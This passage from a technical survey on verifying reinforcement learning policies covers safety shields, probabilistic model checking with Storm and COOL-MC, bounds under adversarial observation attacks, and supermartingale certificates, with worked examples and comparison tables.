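| Model | States | Risk without shield | Risk with separate checks | Risk with growing shield | Allowed by growing shield | Allowed by classical shield |
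|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.062 | 87% | 77% |
| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 54% | 21% |
| Larger drone delivery | 87,000 | 0.912 | 0.139 | 0.197 | 73% | 16% |

Separate checks had no effect in the first two models, where the agents exceeded the limit. They worked well in the third, allowing 92% of actions, but a user couldn't have known this in advance. The growing shield answered at least 700 queries per second and used less than 500 MB of memory.

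Storm computed the lowest achievable risks by standard methods in under a second per model. The safety proofs assume these risks are exact, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of Storm's numbers. A user who wants a strict guarantee should use converged upper bounds instead.

### Trained policies under attack

If the model is small enough to list its states, abstraction is unnecessary. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that queries a trained network in each state and passes the resulting model to Storm. The tool starts from the initial state and adds only states that the policy can reach, so its model can be much smaller than the full one. Gross (2026) applied COOL-MC to a policy that schedules maintenance for three bridges with a shared budget, and found that the policy focused too much on the first bridge. Wear and repair are random in this model, so fixing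 the policy gives a Markov chain with no adversary.

Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, added an attacker who falsifies what the policy observes. The attacker can change one number in the observation by at most ε. They first computed the risk under one particular attack, a standard method that follows the network's gradient. This gives a Markov chain, whose risk is only a lower bound on what other attackers could achieve. To cover all attacks of this size, they collect every action that the policy would take under some allowed false observation:

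```
Ω(s) = { π(s′) : s′ differs from s by at most ε in the attacked number }
```

The attacker chooses among the actions in Ω(s), so the model is an MDP, and its maximum risk is an upper bound on the risk under any such attack. In the paper's example, the state is a number from 0 to 4, and the unattacked policy never reaches 2. With ε = 1, the attacker can make the policy reach 2 with probability 1 by falsifying the observation only in state 1, which it reports as 2.

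An attacker who can keep the system cycling through the same states creates end components in which Maximizer controls every state. Collapsing these end components is enough to make the upper bound converge, but a result from the model checker Storm proves robustness only if it comes from a method with a guaranteed upper bound.

A lower bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state can be enough to show that a policy is unsafe. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) trained agents to avoid moving adversaries, some of which were also learning. Defensive training reduced collisions, but probabilistic model checking found none of the four scenarios safe.

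### Has anyone deflated a game for a trained policy?

None of these studies uses deflation to check a trained policy. The closest is the 2026 version of TEMPEST, which uses it for a shield around a learner:

| Study | Largest model | Method | Time covered | Guaranteed upper bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, randomised policies | 24,184 abstract states | robust value iteration | up to 20 steps | yes |
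| Pranger and colleagues | 186,624 states | value iteration on a game | 14 steps | yes, for those steps |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | over 100,000 states | interval iteration | unlimited | yes |
| Heck and colleagues | 87,000 states | Storm's standard methods | unlimited | if Storm's values are exact |
| Pranger and Könighofer | two grid worlds | game algorithm based on deflation | unlimited | yes |

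As the previous section explains, checking a fixed policy leaves only one player, so collapsing end components is enough, but computing a shield requires the value of a two-player game.

### How far can the models be trusted?

The most common objection is that the number of states grows too large. Pranger and Könighofer concede that their tool works only for small state spaces, because it stores every state separately. One response is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. In the Pac-Man experiment, the coins affect the reward but not whether the ghost catches the player, so the model omits them and has about 100,000 states. Including a hundred coins would multiply that number by 2^100. This approach works only if the part that affects safety is small. COOL-MC builds only the reachable states, but this helps less when there is an attacker, because each additional choice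 makes more states reachable.

Another objection is that the transition probabilities are usually estimated from data. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, construct shields for robust MDPs, so the guarantee holds for the worst probabilities that fit the data. They prove that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in this sense. Combined with sampling methods, the shield guarantees safety with high confidence, and the reward recovers as the number of samples grows. Since a robust MDP is a game against nature, the simple upper bound can stay above the true value here too.

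The data must also describe the opponent the agent will face. In the Pac-Man model, the ghost's behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, so the guarantee doesn't cover a ghost that starts to hunt cleverly. TEMPEST can treat other agents as adversaries, which covers anything they can do in the model. But this makes the shield more cautious. If a guard who only patrols is modelled as an adversary who may give chase, the shield will block routes that are safe in practice.

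A shield also depends on a translation from the system's observations to the states of the model. Pranger and Könighofer generate their grid-world models automatically from the environment's definition, which avoids mismatches, but for other environments the user writes the translation. If an attacker falsifies the observations, the shield looks up the allowed actions for the wrong state. The method of Gross, Simão and colleagues can include such attacks, but the number of possible observations grows quickly. If each of ten numbers can be off by one in either direction, every state has 3^10 = 59,049 possible observations.

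### Certificates without a finite model

A different approach avoids finite models and looks for a single function C on the continuous state space that proves the bound. For a fixed policy, C must satisfy four conditions:

1. C is never negative.
2. C is at most 1 in every initial state.
3. C is at least β in every unsafe state.
4. In every other state, the expected value of C after the next step is no higher than its current value.

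A quantity that obeys the fourth condition is called a supermartingale. Together, the conditions imply that the risk is at most 1/β. Dividing C by β gives the certificate from the section on correctness. The function x = C/β is at least 1 in unsafe states, a Bellman update never raises it elsewhere, and it is at most 1/β at the start.

For example, a drone starts five metres above the ground, and in each step it rises by one metre with probability 2/3 or sinks by one metre with probability 1/3. It can rise without limit, so there are infinitely many states and value iteration can't process them all. Let C = 2^(5−h) at height h. The expected next value is 2/3 · C/2 + 1/3 · 2C = C, so condition 4 holds at every height. C is 1 at the start and 32 on the ground, so the drone crashes with probability at most 1/32, which is also the exact risk.

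Proving that the system also reaches a goal requires a stricter version of condition 4, in which the expected value of C must fall by at least a fixed amount per step while the system is outside the goal and C is below β. This can't continue forever because C is never negative, so the system reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − 1/β. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses a theorem with this bound for continuous-time systems and trains the controller and the certificate together.

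Finding C by hand is hard when the policy is a neural network. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), the leading method also represents C as a neural network and finds it using counterexamples. A learner produces a candidate function, a verifier searches for a state that violates a condition, and the learner trains on that state and tries again. The guarantee depends only on the verifier, not on how the function was found. Changing the system can invalidate the certificate, and *VeRecycle* studies how to recover guarantees from old certificates when this happens.

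End components cause no errors here, since any function that passes the test is a valid bound. But condition 4 must be strict when reaching the goal matters, because otherwise the system could circulate in an end component forever. With an adversary, condition 4 would have to hold for each of the adversary's actions in every state.

These methods lack the lower bound L on the risk. If bounded value iteration ends with L above the permitted risk, the policy is unsafe. If the search for a certificate fails, the policy may be unsafe, but the network for C may also be too small or the learner may need more time. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a one-sided bound, because computing the exact probability is generally intractable in its setting. Its function never exceeds the probability of reaching the goal safely, so if the certified value is 0.7, the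 true probability could be 0.71 or 0.99.
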